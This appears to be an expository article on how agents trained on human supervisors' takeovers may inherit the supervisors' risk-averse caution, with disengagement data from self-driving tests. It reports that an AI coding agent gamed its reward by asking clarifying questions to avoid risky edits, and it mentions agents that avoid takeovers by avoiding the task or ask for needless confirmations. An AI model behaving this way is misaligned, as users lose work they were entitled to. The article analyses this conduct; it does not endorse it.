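# Risk-averse human supervisors and the caution that agents learn from their takeovers

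## How agents learn from takeovers, and what risk aversion means

Learning from takeovers is a way of training robots, vehicles and software agents while a human supervisor watches them work. The supervisor lets the agent act, takes control when something looks wrong, and hands control back once the trouble is over. Engineers log these episodes and use them to change the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Most papers call the takeover an "intervention", while road testers usually call it a "disengagement".

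Learning from takeovers grew out of a weakness in behavioural cloning, in which engineers record an expert doing the task and train a policy to copy the recording. The policy's small errors lead it into situations that the expert never encountered, where it has no example to follow. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, addressed this by letting the half-trained agent act and asking the expert for the right action in each situation it reached. This works in theory but is miserable for a human driver, who has to steer a car that does not respond to the wheel. With takeovers, the driver can control the car for as long as they want.

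Takeover data also reflect the supervisor's temperament. One supervisor takes the wheel where another would wait, so what the agent learns depends on who was supervising it.

### One round of training

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) set out the procedure in a form that robotics groups still use ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The agent had to drive along a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, weaving between the cars without leaving the road. The researchers first trained a prior policy, the one the agent had before any takeover, by behavioural cloning on 10,000 recorded driver actions.

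In each round that followed, the policy drove while a human driver watched. When the driver judged that the car had entered an unsafe state, they took control by turning the steering wheel, steered back to safety, and pressed a button to return control to the policy. The software stored data only from the stretches in which the human drove, pairing each of the driver's actions with what the agent could observe at that moment. At the end of the round, the team added the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trained the next policy on the whole set. Each of the five rounds yielded about 2,000 driver actions, except the last, which yielded fewer because by then the policy mostly avoided unsafe states by itself. The resulting policies needed less data than those from DAgger or behavioural cloning, trained more stably, and drove more like a person.

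Kelly and colleagues define the safe states as those that the supervisor judges to be safe. They do not measure the boundary with an instrument, and a different driver would draw it elsewhere.

Recent robot systems still learn from human takeovers. In the desktop robot work of *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), operators step in when execution "stalls, errs, or becomes unsafe" and return control after the recovery. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes fleets of up to 96 robots that started with policies from a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger and then learned from their own successful runs. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a robot model that folds laundry and makes espresso, trained on the robot's autonomous runs and on corrections that experts made by remote control during those runs.

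Software agents have the same loop, with clicks and form entries instead of steering. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each carried out 20 web tasks alongside a browser agent that they could pause, override and resume. Some routinely returned control after a short correction, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves.

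### Copying the correction, or penalising what led to it

In a log of takeovers, the correction (the supervisor's actions while in control) shows the agent what to do in that situation, and the timing shows what the supervisor would not accept. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the supervisor as two functions, one that gives the probability of taking over and another that gives the corrective action.

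*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent driving a rally car that begins to skid off the track. The expert takes over, recovers, and returns control. The paper argues that the agent should learn how to recover from a skid, and also that the middle of the track is a better place to be than the edge. It calls the correction explicit feedback and the timing implicit feedback. The agent learns to copy the expert's actions, and it treats its own driving as "good enough" during the long stretch without a takeover and as bad during the last stretch before one.

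HG-DAgger uses only the corrections. That was the usual choice for years, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) still finds that most of the work it reviews considers only the correction itself, not when or why the person decided to make it. Spencer and colleagues point out that an agent trained only on corrections learns to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them.

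*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the timing of takeovers to train the agent. It gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it would do much better to avoid the situation altogether. *RLIF* therefore gives the agent a reward of −1, a takeover penalty, for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step. It then applies reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Because the only nonzero reward is negative, the policy shifts towards behaviour that leads to fewer takeovers.

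With this method the supervisor need not be any good at the task, as long as the supervisor can recognise when it is going badly. In one of their simulated walking tasks the correcting expert performed at about 20% of the reference level. An agent trained by RLIF on that expert's takeovers reached about 103%, while HG-DAgger reached about 12%. But when the same weak expert took over at random moments, RLIF fell to about 19%, with wide variation between runs. The information was in the timing, so whatever distorts the timing distorts what the agent learns. (The penalty also has a well-known way of going wrong, since an agent can avoid takeovers by avoiding the task.)

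### The threshold rule

To test such methods without hiring people, researchers need a formula for when a supervisor takes over. The standard one compares the agent's action with the best action available:

$$Q(s, a_{\text{best}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{agent}}) > B$$

Here s is the current situation, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, meaning the total expected score on the task objective if the agent takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The task objective is whatever the agent is meant to achieve, such as arriving safely and promptly, and doesn't include anyone's attitude to risk. The left-hand side is the value loss, which is how much worse the agent's action is than the best one. B is the most value loss the supervisor will tolerate.

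Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for a parcel and loses one point for every second on the way. At a fork, the short corridor has an expected score of 70 and the long corridor an expected score of 64. If the robot turns into the long corridor, the value loss is 6 points, so a supervisor with a tolerance of B = 5 takes over and a supervisor with B = 10 does not. If the two corridors were equally good, the value loss would be zero, and no supervisor who follows the rule would take over, however small the tolerance. A takeover in that case would be precautionary, meaning that it happens even though the agent's action loses no value.

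Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, use this rule as their default simulated supervisor. They show that takeovers carry more information about the task as B approaches zero and less as it grows. A supervisor with a large B objects only to disasters, so the agent can behave badly in many ways without being corrected. Luo and colleagues use nearly the same rule but add noise: their simulated supervisor takes over with a high probability, such as 95%, when the gap exceeds the threshold, and with the remaining 5% when it does not. The stray takeovers in this model occur at random, whereas a nervous person's takeovers cluster around the places that make the person nervous.

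Luo and colleagues concede that the rule may not fully represent human behaviour, so they also ran trials with a human operator, who trained a robot arm to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes. The eight participants whom Teegavarapu and colleagues observed tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, whatever the value loss of its latest action. The driving literature makes similar simplifications. In *TakeAD* (2025), the "expert" is a rule-based program that takes the wheel for two seconds when, among other triggers, it predicts a collision. Unlike a human driver, the program isn't influenced by concern for passengers or an employer. *DTCCL* (2025), on autonomous buses, treats every disengagement as a high-value training sample, which is sensible only if drivers disengage because the bus was driving badly. *DRARL* (2025) is an exception. Using robotaxi data, Zhou, Zhang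 and colleagues argue that some takeovers are casual, reflect no fault in the policy, and should stay out of the training set.

### Risk neutrality, risk aversion and CVaR

The threshold rule is risk-neutral because it relies on Q, which is an expected value. Q averages all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so two actions with the same average count as equally good even if one is perfectly safe and the other occasionally ends in a wreck.

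Suppose someone can choose between €90 for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of winning €100 and a 5% chance of losing €60. The gamble's average result is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 60 = €92. A risk-neutral person considers only the averages and takes the gamble. A risk-averse person may take the €90, giving up €2 on average to avoid the chance of losing €60. This choice need not be a mistake, since both people know the probabilities and the sums. They differ in their risk attitude, which here means how much extra weight they give to the bad outcome beyond its probability and size.

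There are several ways to quantify risk aversion. Engineers often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For the gamble, the worst 5% consists only of the loss, so the CVaR is −€60. The worst 10% is half loss and half win, which gives a CVaR of €20. At 100%, the CVaR is the ordinary average, €92. For any share α of at least 5%, the CVaR of this gamble is 100 − 8/α euros.

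The certain €90 has a CVaR of €90 whatever the share α. So somebody who ranks options by CVaR prefers the gamble when α is above 80% and the sure thing when it is below. Lowering α makes the person more risk-averse, from risk neutral at 100% to considering only the worst case as α approaches zero.

The threshold B does not show whether a supervisor is risk-averse. A supervisor with a very low B objects to small problems, and objects to a slow corridor as readily as to a near miss if the two are equally bad on average. A risk-averse supervisor might tolerate any number of slow corridors and take over only where there is a small chance of a very bad outcome.

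### Dislike of risk, uncertainty and discomfort

Not every takeover that looks nervous comes from risk aversion. For example, a supervisor might grab the wheel when the car is about to pass a cyclist without being risk-averse.

The supervisor may know that the car handles this manoeuvre safely in all but a tiny fraction of cases, yet give that fraction more weight than its probability and severity warrant. This is risk aversion. A supervisor who is not risk-averse may also take over. They may not know whether the car has detected the cyclist, and if they think there is one chance in twenty that it has not, the expected harm alone justifies taking over. Or they may be sure that nobody will get hurt and simply dislike being thrown sideways as the car swings out.

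These reasons for taking over look the same from outside, because the supervisor turns the wheel at the same place by the same angle and the log records one takeover. But they have different remedies. A display that marks the detected cyclist would calm the uncertain supervisor, and a gentler line past the bicycle would satisfy the uncomfortable one. Neither need make much difference to a supervisor who already knew the odds and disliked them. Discomfort also raises the question of whether a smooth ride is part of the task objective. Whoever sets the task decides that, and if it is, the swerve did have a value loss.

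Self-reports do not always settle the matter either. Some of the web users studied by Guo and colleagues stopped the agent early to prevent mistakes, especially ones they could not undo. They did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. They could have been acting on a dislike of irreversible loss, but they could equally have made a reasonable estimate that an agent that had failed before would fail again.

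The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Kelly and colleagues' "risk metric", which they also call "doubt", measures disagreement among the neural networks that together make up the policy. Disagreement is high in situations that the training data covered poorly, and it is unrelated to how much anyone minds a bad outcome.

### What inherited caution would look like

Inherited caution is caution that a trained policy learns from its supervisor's takeovers rather than from the task objective. A self-driving car might wait a long time at junctions despite ample gaps in the traffic, or brake for every parked van. A robot arm might creep towards an object, hover above it and draw back just before contact, until the task times out. A software agent might ask for confirmation before easily undone steps, draft an email but never send it, or hand the task back without starting it.

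Behaviour of this kind exists, though it may have another cause. Guo and colleagues note that agents often interrupt their users with needless requests for confirmation, but do not trace the habit to training on takeovers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company that makes the code editor Cursor, describes a better-documented case. They trained a coding agent on its users' responses, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function did not penalise it for code it had not written. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function; they write that the rate of editing would otherwise have dropped precipitously. The case is only an analogy, since no supervisor took control, but it shows that an agent can come to look prudent because it is not penalised for inaction.

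Slow or hesitant behaviour is not enough to identify inherited caution. A car that drives slowly past a school as children leave may be doing what the task objective requires, and a robot arm that hesitates may have done so before anyone corrected it. Identifying inherited caution requires comparing the trained policy with the policy from before the takeovers, scoring both on the task objective, and finding that the takeovers added caution that the objective does not justify.

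## Why a cautious supervisor takes over before anything is lost

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to join a busy road. It can merge into the next gap, which saves 10 seconds, or wait for a bigger one. Merging carries a 1% chance of a conflict, in which another car has to brake and both get stuck, and that costs 200 seconds. Waiting counts as zero. (The conflict is a delay rather than a crash so that seconds can measure everything.) The expected value of merging is

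$$10 - 0.01 \times 200 = +8 \text{ seconds}$$

Merging is therefore the better action, and a car that merges has no value loss. A supervisor who followed the threshold rule would let the car merge. If the supervisor brakes instead, that is a precautionary takeover, which adds 8 seconds to the trip on average.

Many sensible people would still brake. The calculation above uses the true chance and the true cost, but a supervisor must use their own estimate of the chance, p, and the loss as they see it, L. They value merging at 10 − pL and take over when that value is negative.

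A supervisor who thinks the chance of a conflict is 4%, when it is really 1%, expects 10 − 0.04 × 200 = +2 from leaving the car alone, and so doesn't take over. Another supervisor knows the chance is 1% but expects to be blamed for any conflict, and so counts the loss as 400 instead of 200. That gives 10 − 0.01 × 400 = +6, so this supervisor doesn't take over either. But a supervisor who both overestimates the chance and fears blame gets 10 − 0.04 × 400 = −6, and brakes.

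Risk aversion alone can lead a supervisor to take over, even one who estimates the chance and the size of the loss correctly. Suppose the supervisor judges an action by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, the CVaR measure introduced earlier. Out of 100 merges, the worst five are the one conflict, which ends at 10 − 200 = −190 seconds, and four ordinary merges at +10 seconds each. Their average is −30 seconds.

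| Supervisor | Chance of conflict | Loss counted | Value of merging | Takes over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and risk-neutral | 1% | 200 s | +8 | No |
| Overestimates the chance | 4% | 200 s | +2 | No |
| Fears blame | 1% | 400 s | +6 | No |
| Overestimates the chance and fears blame | 4% | 400 s | −6 | Yes |
| Accurate, judges by the worst 5% | 1% | 200 s | −30 | Yes |

One condition combines belief, stakes and risk attitude. If the supervisor judges merging by the worst share α of outcomes, and α is at least p, merging is worth 10 − pL/α, so they take over when pL/α exceeds 10. With the true figures and no risk aversion, pL/α is 2, so it must grow more than fivefold before they take over. The mistaken belief multiplies it by four, the blame by two, and judging by the worst 5% of outcomes by twenty.

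Because the factors multiply, different supervisors can arrive at the same number. Someone who thinks the chance is 4%, has no fear of blame and judges by the worst half of outcomes also gets −6. This makes it hard to infer a supervisor's risk attitude from takeovers, a problem covered in a later section.

### Not knowing what the agent will do next

A supervisor usually can't see what the car has detected or which gap it is aiming for, and by the time the wheel turns it may be too late to react. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 90% chance that the car will take the good gap, worth +8, and a 10% chance that it will pull into one that is far too small, worth −100. Letting the car continue is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8 on average, so the supervisor brakes. If the car was going for the good gap, the takeover was precautionary, but it was still the right decision given what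 the supervisor knew.

An agent's recent mistakes are another reason to expect trouble. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that a record of earlier errors in AI coding agents' logs improved forecasts of later ones, though the analysis was exploratory and the test sessions contained only 52 incidents. They then built a simulation in which one error makes the next more likely, and trained a program to decide when a human should be in control. When they tripled the strength of this effect, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6% in runs that began with the AI in charge. In such a model, it can be worthwhile to keep checking the agent's work after the visible damage is gone, even if the present state of the work shows no reason to.

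Psychologists have tested a similar account on parents, who face the same choice when a small child struggles with a shoe. In the model of Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, the parent decides every second whether to let the child go on trying, which is worth

$$V_{\text{continue}} = -r_c + q \, r_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\, V_{\text{next}}$$

Here q is the parent's estimate of the chance that the child succeeds on this attempt, r_success is the reward if the child manages alone, and r_c is the penalty for waiting. V_next is the value of the situation after one more failure, which lowers q. Taking over is certain to finish the task but brings a smaller reward, because the child has learned nothing. The parent takes over once the value of continuing falls below that smaller reward.

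The team compared the model with 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on unfamiliar hockey gear, an 11-step task. Parents took over more steps when they rated their child as less capable and when the step was harder. They took over fewer when a note had told them that getting dressed teaches problem-solving and self-confidence. *The cognitive science of caregiving*, a related conference summary by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), draws on data from more than 400 parents and reports that they often step in needlessly because they misjudge both the child's ability and the value of letting the child try.

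The model uses only expected rewards, so it can produce needless takeovers without risk aversion. Shachnai and colleagues suggest that an anxious parent may see failure as more costly, which would raise L in the merging example. The comparison with robots is limited because parents want their children to learn, and a safety driver has no such attachment to the car. But the note did change what parents did, and a company can also give its safety drivers a note.

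### Blame, instructions and the price of taking over

If the supervisor lets the car merge and a conflict follows, they are the person who could have prevented it. *Autonomous vehicles*, from the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, points out that a driver could be at fault for a collision if they failed to intervene when the system required it. If the supervisor takes over and causes a delay of 8 seconds, nobody investigates, and it is hard to prove that the delay was unnecessary because nobody sees what the car would have done.

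A needless takeover also mostly inconveniences people other than the driver. The passenger arrives later, while the driver earns the same wage. If the driver gives no weight to the 10 seconds a merge would save, merging is worth −pL to them, which is negative for any chance of conflict above zero. Such a driver has reason to take over even if they neither dislike risk nor misjudge it.

In another of Yan and colleagues' simulations, raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline reduced the share of time under human control from 76.0% to 13.7%, again in runs that began with the AI in charge. A tired or worried person may not respond to such costs as neatly as their trained program did. Still, tapping a brake pedal once is about as little effort as a takeover can require.

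Companies that test self-driving cars give safety drivers even less reason to hesitate by asking them to take over. According to 4brad's *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, a 2017 blog post on the state's test records, companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubts. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* quotes Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, describing the same policy. Its drivers "err on the side of caution" and are trained to take over in many situations where safe operation does not require it.

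An instruction of this kind makes the decision depend on p alone. A 1% chance of conflict counts as a doubt whether the merge saves ten seconds or ten minutes. Drivers still differ, however, because somebody has to decide what counts as a doubt, and the 4brad post notes that this varies between drivers and between companies. Some of that variation comes from hiring and training, on which the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance in *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019).

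The instruction is sensible for a test drive. In its report on 2016, Waymo called disengagements "a natural part of the testing process". The company gains almost nothing from saving ten seconds on a test route, and a collision could set back the whole programme. But passengers in a commercial robotaxi care about those seconds, so a takeover that was right for the test can be misleading as training data for the car the company eventually puts into service.

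### Giving rare losses extra weight

CVaR is a convenient way to write down risk aversion, but economists who study how people actually choose more often use prospect theory. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, brought it into robotics so that robots could predict their human partners. The theory changes both parts of the expected-value sum. It multiplies losses by a factor λ, where a value above 1 means that losses hurt more than equal gains please. It also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

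$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\left(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When γ is below 1, small probabilities get more weight than they should and large ones get less. (The full version also flattens the difference between large amounts and larger ones, and allows separate values of γ for gains and losses. The sums below leave both out.)

With illustrative values of γ = 0.7 and λ = 2, the merging car's 1% chance of conflict counts as about 3.9% once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, as Kwon and colleagues do. Overweighting that chance alone lowers the value of merging to +2.3, and doubling the losses alone lowers it to +6.1. Together they lower it to −5.0, so the supervisor takes over. These figures are close to those for the supervisor with the mistaken belief and the fear of blame, even though this supervisor knows the odds and has no boss to answer to.

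Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light and a late fee if they stopped. In one version the light turned red only 5% of the time, and accelerating had the better expected value. Most people stopped anyway, even when the question gave the exact probability, so ignorance of the odds can't be the whole explanation.

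The result holds when the options' expected values are close. When they were far apart, people chose the better option 93% of the time. In a second task, building a tower of cups with a robot, the expected values were nearly equal. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. In the laboratory sessions, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

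The people in these experiments were choosing their own actions, not supervising an agent they could take control from. It is a reasonable guess that a person who stops at the light would also stop a car that was about to drive through it, but the experiments did not test this. Close decisions matter here because a competent agent's remaining choices may often be between saving a little time and avoiding a small chance of trouble.

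### A takeover model, and where risk would enter it

Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, combine most of these considerations in a model that they also use to train robots. They imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person may step in because they expect the robot to hit the jar, and would be less likely to bother if the jar were plastic. The person also has to decide before seeing what the robot does. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a takeover is

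$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\Big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, a_{\text{robot}})\big] - c\Big)$$

The first term is the value of the action the supervisor would take if in control. The model draws this action at random, favouring actions with higher values. The second term is the average value of what the supervisor expects the robot to do, which may differ from what it is about to do. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so zero becomes 50%, +2 becomes about 98% and −2 becomes about 2%.

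This is a softer version of the threshold rule, with the supervisor's expectation in place of the robot's real action and c in place of the tolerance B. Suppose the supervisor is sure that the car will merge and would merge too. The two values cancel, leaving a takeover probability of Φ(−c), which is about 2% when c = 2 and 50% when c = 0. So the model produces needless takeovers when c is small, but it produces them wherever the supervisor and the robot agree, as often on an empty road as at a tight merge.

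The reason is that the formula is risk-neutral, like the threshold rule. Q is already an expected value, and the second term averages again over the actions that the robot might take. To represent a risk-averse supervisor, one could replace both averages with CVaR:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\Big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{human}) - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{robot}) - c\Big)$$

For the merging car with α = 5% and c = 2, waiting has a CVaR of 0 and merging has a CVaR of −30. The term in brackets is 0 + 30 − 2 = 28, so a takeover is almost certain. In the original model, the term for a supervisor who preferred to wait would be 0 − 8 − 2 = −10, and the supervisor would almost never take over. The random draw of the supervisor's own action needs the same change, or the simulated supervisor would take over and then merge.

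Instead of using CVaR, Yan and colleagues subtract a penalty for every fluctuation in the quality of the work, weighted by the decision-maker's risk preference. This penalizes sudden improvements as much as sudden losses, so it suits a manager who wants predictability more than it suits a driver who fears a collision.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their formula on ten people who supervised a robot arm putting a block through a hole in a box. It predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds or a baseline that always guessed no takeover. This is decent support for the idea that supervisors compare their own action with the one they expect from the robot. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık did not compare the formula with a risk-sensitive version, and they acknowledge that it ignores how people wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before stepping in.

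The formula has no separate term for the supervisor's risk aversion, and this affects training. One network represents the supervisor's preferences and later serves as the robot's policy. A second network represents the supervisor's expectations of the robot. If a supervisor takes over partly out of risk aversion, the fitting procedure can attribute the takeovers to those expectations, or it can build the caution into the robot's policy.

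### Supervisors who take over too little or too late

Each of these factors can also keep a supervisor from taking over when they should. Suppose the true chance of a conflict is 8%, so that merging is worth −6. A supervisor who trusts the car and believes the chance is 1% calculates +8 and does nothing. In the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the car's sensors had recognised the pedestrian six seconds before the impact, but the car took no action and the safety driver did not intervene, Automotive Testing Technology International reported. The driver's inaction alone does not show whether they trusted the car too much, but failures like this lead companies to tell drivers to act on any doubt.

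An impatient supervisor overvalues the time saved by merging. At a 6% chance of conflict, merging is worth 10 − 12 = −2, but a supervisor to whom 10 seconds feel like 20 values it at 20 − 12 = +8 and lets the car merge. The same supervisor might also take over from a car that is rightly waiting and steer it into the gap. Training an agent on such takeovers could make it hasty.

People sometimes take over because a robot has stalled or is being inefficient, not to protect it from a rare disaster. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Teegavarapu et al., 2026), novices watching a robot explore a building relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping, to decide when to step in. One experienced operator gave the robot time to explore, then took over because its route was inefficient.

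In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected people to interrupt a bad robot too often and a good one too seldom. They had 60 people supervise a robot arm that was placing coloured shapes into holes. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest.

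Instead, people corrected the good robot in 9.8% of the attempts where it would have succeeded anyway, compared with only 2.0% for the bad robot. They also left more of the bad robot's failures uncorrected. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and react to the first sign of a mistake, while they give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

A misplaced shape harms nobody, so people may behave differently around traffic. But if supervisors become stricter as an agent improves, precautionary takeovers won't necessarily become rarer with further rounds of training. They could make up a growing share of the data, since a better agent makes fewer real errors.

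## What records and studies show about the reasons for takeovers

To tell whether a takeover was precautionary, someone has to know what the agent would have done if the supervisor had let it continue, and the takeover prevents anyone from observing that. Companies that test self-driving cars try to work this out by replaying takeovers in simulation. Other researchers ask drivers for their reasons or study recordings of the road. With a simulated robot arm, researchers can calculate how good each action was.

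### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Google's 2015 report to California, made before its self-driving project became Waymo, listed 69 events in which, by the company's own judgement, safe operation required the driver to take over. Google simulated each event to predict what the car and everyone around it would have done if the driver had not taken over. In 13 of the 69, the car would have touched something. The car's own behaviour would have caused ten of these contacts, two of them with traffic cones. In the other three, another driver made the dangerous move, and Google thought a human could have avoided the contact but its car would not have.

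That leaves 56 takeovers, or 81%, after which the car would very likely have hit nothing. In each one, though, the simulation showed driving behavior that could cause a contact in other circumstances, such as misreading a traffic light, yielding badly to a cyclist or breaking a traffic law, so these takeovers were not needless. If the task objective includes driving properly, many of them responded to a real value loss.

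The total of 69 also leaves out the takeovers that matter most here, those in which a nervous driver grabs the wheel from a car that is coping well. Google used the simulator to decide which takeovers had safety significance, and reported only those. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, likewise note that Waymo disregards disengagements where nothing bad would have happened.

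Waymo later published data that included every disengagement. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. It counts any contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. There were 18 actual contacts and 29 that simulations predicted would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Five of the simulated contacts would have been hard enough to set off an airbag.

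The simulation starts from the car's position and speed when the operator took over. It runs the software version the car was using that day on the recorded sensor data and predicts the car's path for the next few seconds. If that path overlaps with another road user's recorded path, the two might have collided. But the other person was reacting to a car under human control, and might have braked or swerved if the car had followed the predicted path. The engineers therefore replace that person's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions, and count a contact only if the car and the other road user still touch.

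In some cases the operator's caution was clearly justified. In four of the simulated contacts, the car was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time. In the simulation, the car made its turn and the two vehicles collided.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If that percentage covers the same miles as the 29 simulated contacts, there were at least 29,000 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of automated driving as a disengagement, even when an operator takes the wheel to park at the end of a shift, and they write that only a tiny fraction were related to safety. The percentage therefore doesn't show how often operators take over out of needless caution.

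An operator may also take over because the car is too timid. To explain their method, Schwall and colleagues imagine a car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The operator can see that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, so they take over and resume the original speed. This takeover doesn't prevent any contact either, but an agent that copied it would become bolder.

### Near misses and chance

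A count of contacts doesn't show how close the car came to hitting someone. Suppose a safety driver brakes because the car seems about to pass too close to a pedestrian. If the simulation shows that the car would have left five metres of space, the takeover was precautionary. If it would have left two centimetres, the car's driving was unacceptable even though it would have hit nobody. A count of contacts records both cases as successes. It also misses a car running a red light on an empty street at night.

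Google's figures depend heavily on this choice of standard. Of the 69 takeovers, 13 were justified if only a contact counts, but as many as all 69 could have been if a near miss or a traffic violation is enough. Outsiders can't recalculate the 2020 figures using the broader standard, because Schwall and colleagues report only contacts, although Waymo also checks each disengagement for near misses.

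A separate problem is that chance can make a justified takeover look needless. In the merging example from the previous section, a supervisor was right to brake at an 8% chance of conflict. If engineers could replay 100 such merges exactly as they would have gone without the takeover, only about eight would end in a conflict. The other 92 takeovers would look needless, even though the supervisor had the same good reason to brake each time.

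Running many versions of each event helps with this. Google said its simulator could generate thousands, varying the speeds, timings and angles. For the 2020 figures, Schwall and colleagues used a simpler model in which other road users respond to a given situation in only one way. They describe such simulations as informative but not definitive.

Publishing disengagement counts may also change how safety drivers behave. Journalists and investors use the counts to compare companies, which gives a company a reason to tell its drivers to let the car continue in borderline situations. That would reduce precautionary takeovers, so the count might fall even if the car had not improved. It could also make drivers take over too late when they need to.

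### The causes that companies report to California

California requires companies to report their disengagements every year and to describe what caused each one. Khan and colleagues analysed 14,778 of these reports from 2022 and 2023. A human driver started the disengagement in 86% of cases, and the automated system in nearly all the rest.

The 86% shows who ended the automated driving, but not why. Khan and colleagues write that safety drivers often disengaged out of "an abundance of caution", as their instructions required, but give no count of these cases. They attribute "some" of the driver-initiated disengagements to such caution in their summary, and "many" in the body of the paper.

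The reports would be a poor basis for a count anyway. The 8,216 reports for 2022 contained only 238 different descriptions, and the 6,562 for 2023 contained only 304, so companies were mostly reusing stock phrases. In an earlier analysis of reports from 2014 to 2018, researchers set aside about 147,000 of 159,840 disengagements because the two companies that reported them had described every human-initiated one as "operator takeover".

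Khan and colleagues sort the descriptions into six kinds of fault in the automated system, such as mispredicting another road user's path, and one category for outside causes, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre. They attribute about 1% of disengagements to outside causes. No category covers drivers who took over because they felt uneasy while the car was driving well, although the paper elsewhere lists "driver caution, judgement, or preference" among the general reasons for disengaging.

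A takeover record can list a supervisor's worry as a fault of the car. Suppose a car correctly predicts that a cyclist will ride straight on, but the safety driver brakes because the cyclist might swerve. If the company writes that the car mispredicted the cyclist's path, the takeover counts as a prediction error in the statistics. An engineer who later trains a car on that log can't tell from it that the prediction was right.

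The share of reports in each category also varies from year to year. Planning faults fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while system faults rose from 11% to 24%. Khan and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including new software, changes in where the cars drove, and differences in how companies describe events. The mix of companies also matters a great deal, since Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. In addition, each company decides for itself which takeovers it has to report.

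### Tesla drivers' own accounts

Another way to learn why drivers take over is to ask them. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot whether they ever switched off their driver-assistance systems, and why. Most also had Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which extended driver assistance beyond highways. Both systems steer and control the speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible for the car.

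Some of the drivers' reasons for taking over match those of the cautious supervisor in the previous section. FSD Beta users took over before the car could attempt a manoeuvre because they trusted their own skill more than the car's. Nordhoff and De Winter link this to discomfort, distrust and feeling unsafe, and write that it contributed to frequent takeovers. Tesla had encouraged vigilance, warning participants by email that the system could malfunction at the worst possible moment.

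Drivers also took over because the car's erratic movements made a passenger uncomfortable, because they expected the car to confuse or anger other road users, or because they were embarrassed by its behaviour. These drivers may not have expected a collision. Whether their takeovers were precautionary depends on the task objective. The car was making a mistake if the objective includes the passenger's comfort and courtesy to other drivers, but perhaps not if it covers only safe and prompt arrival.

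Other interviewees wanted the car to be less cautious. They sped up to close the gap to the vehicle in front, overtook slower traffic, or took over because they were in a hurry. They complained that some lane changes were too conservative and others too aggressive. Some took over because they enjoyed driving. A car trained on all these takeovers together could become more cautious in some situations and less cautious in others.

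The interviews can't show how often each reason occurs. Nordhoff and De Winter listed any reason that came up at least five times. They recruited interviewees through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Some liked to test the limits of each new software release, which is an unusual reason to drive. People may also remember an embarrassing takeover better than routine ones.

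### Takeovers recorded on ordinary roads

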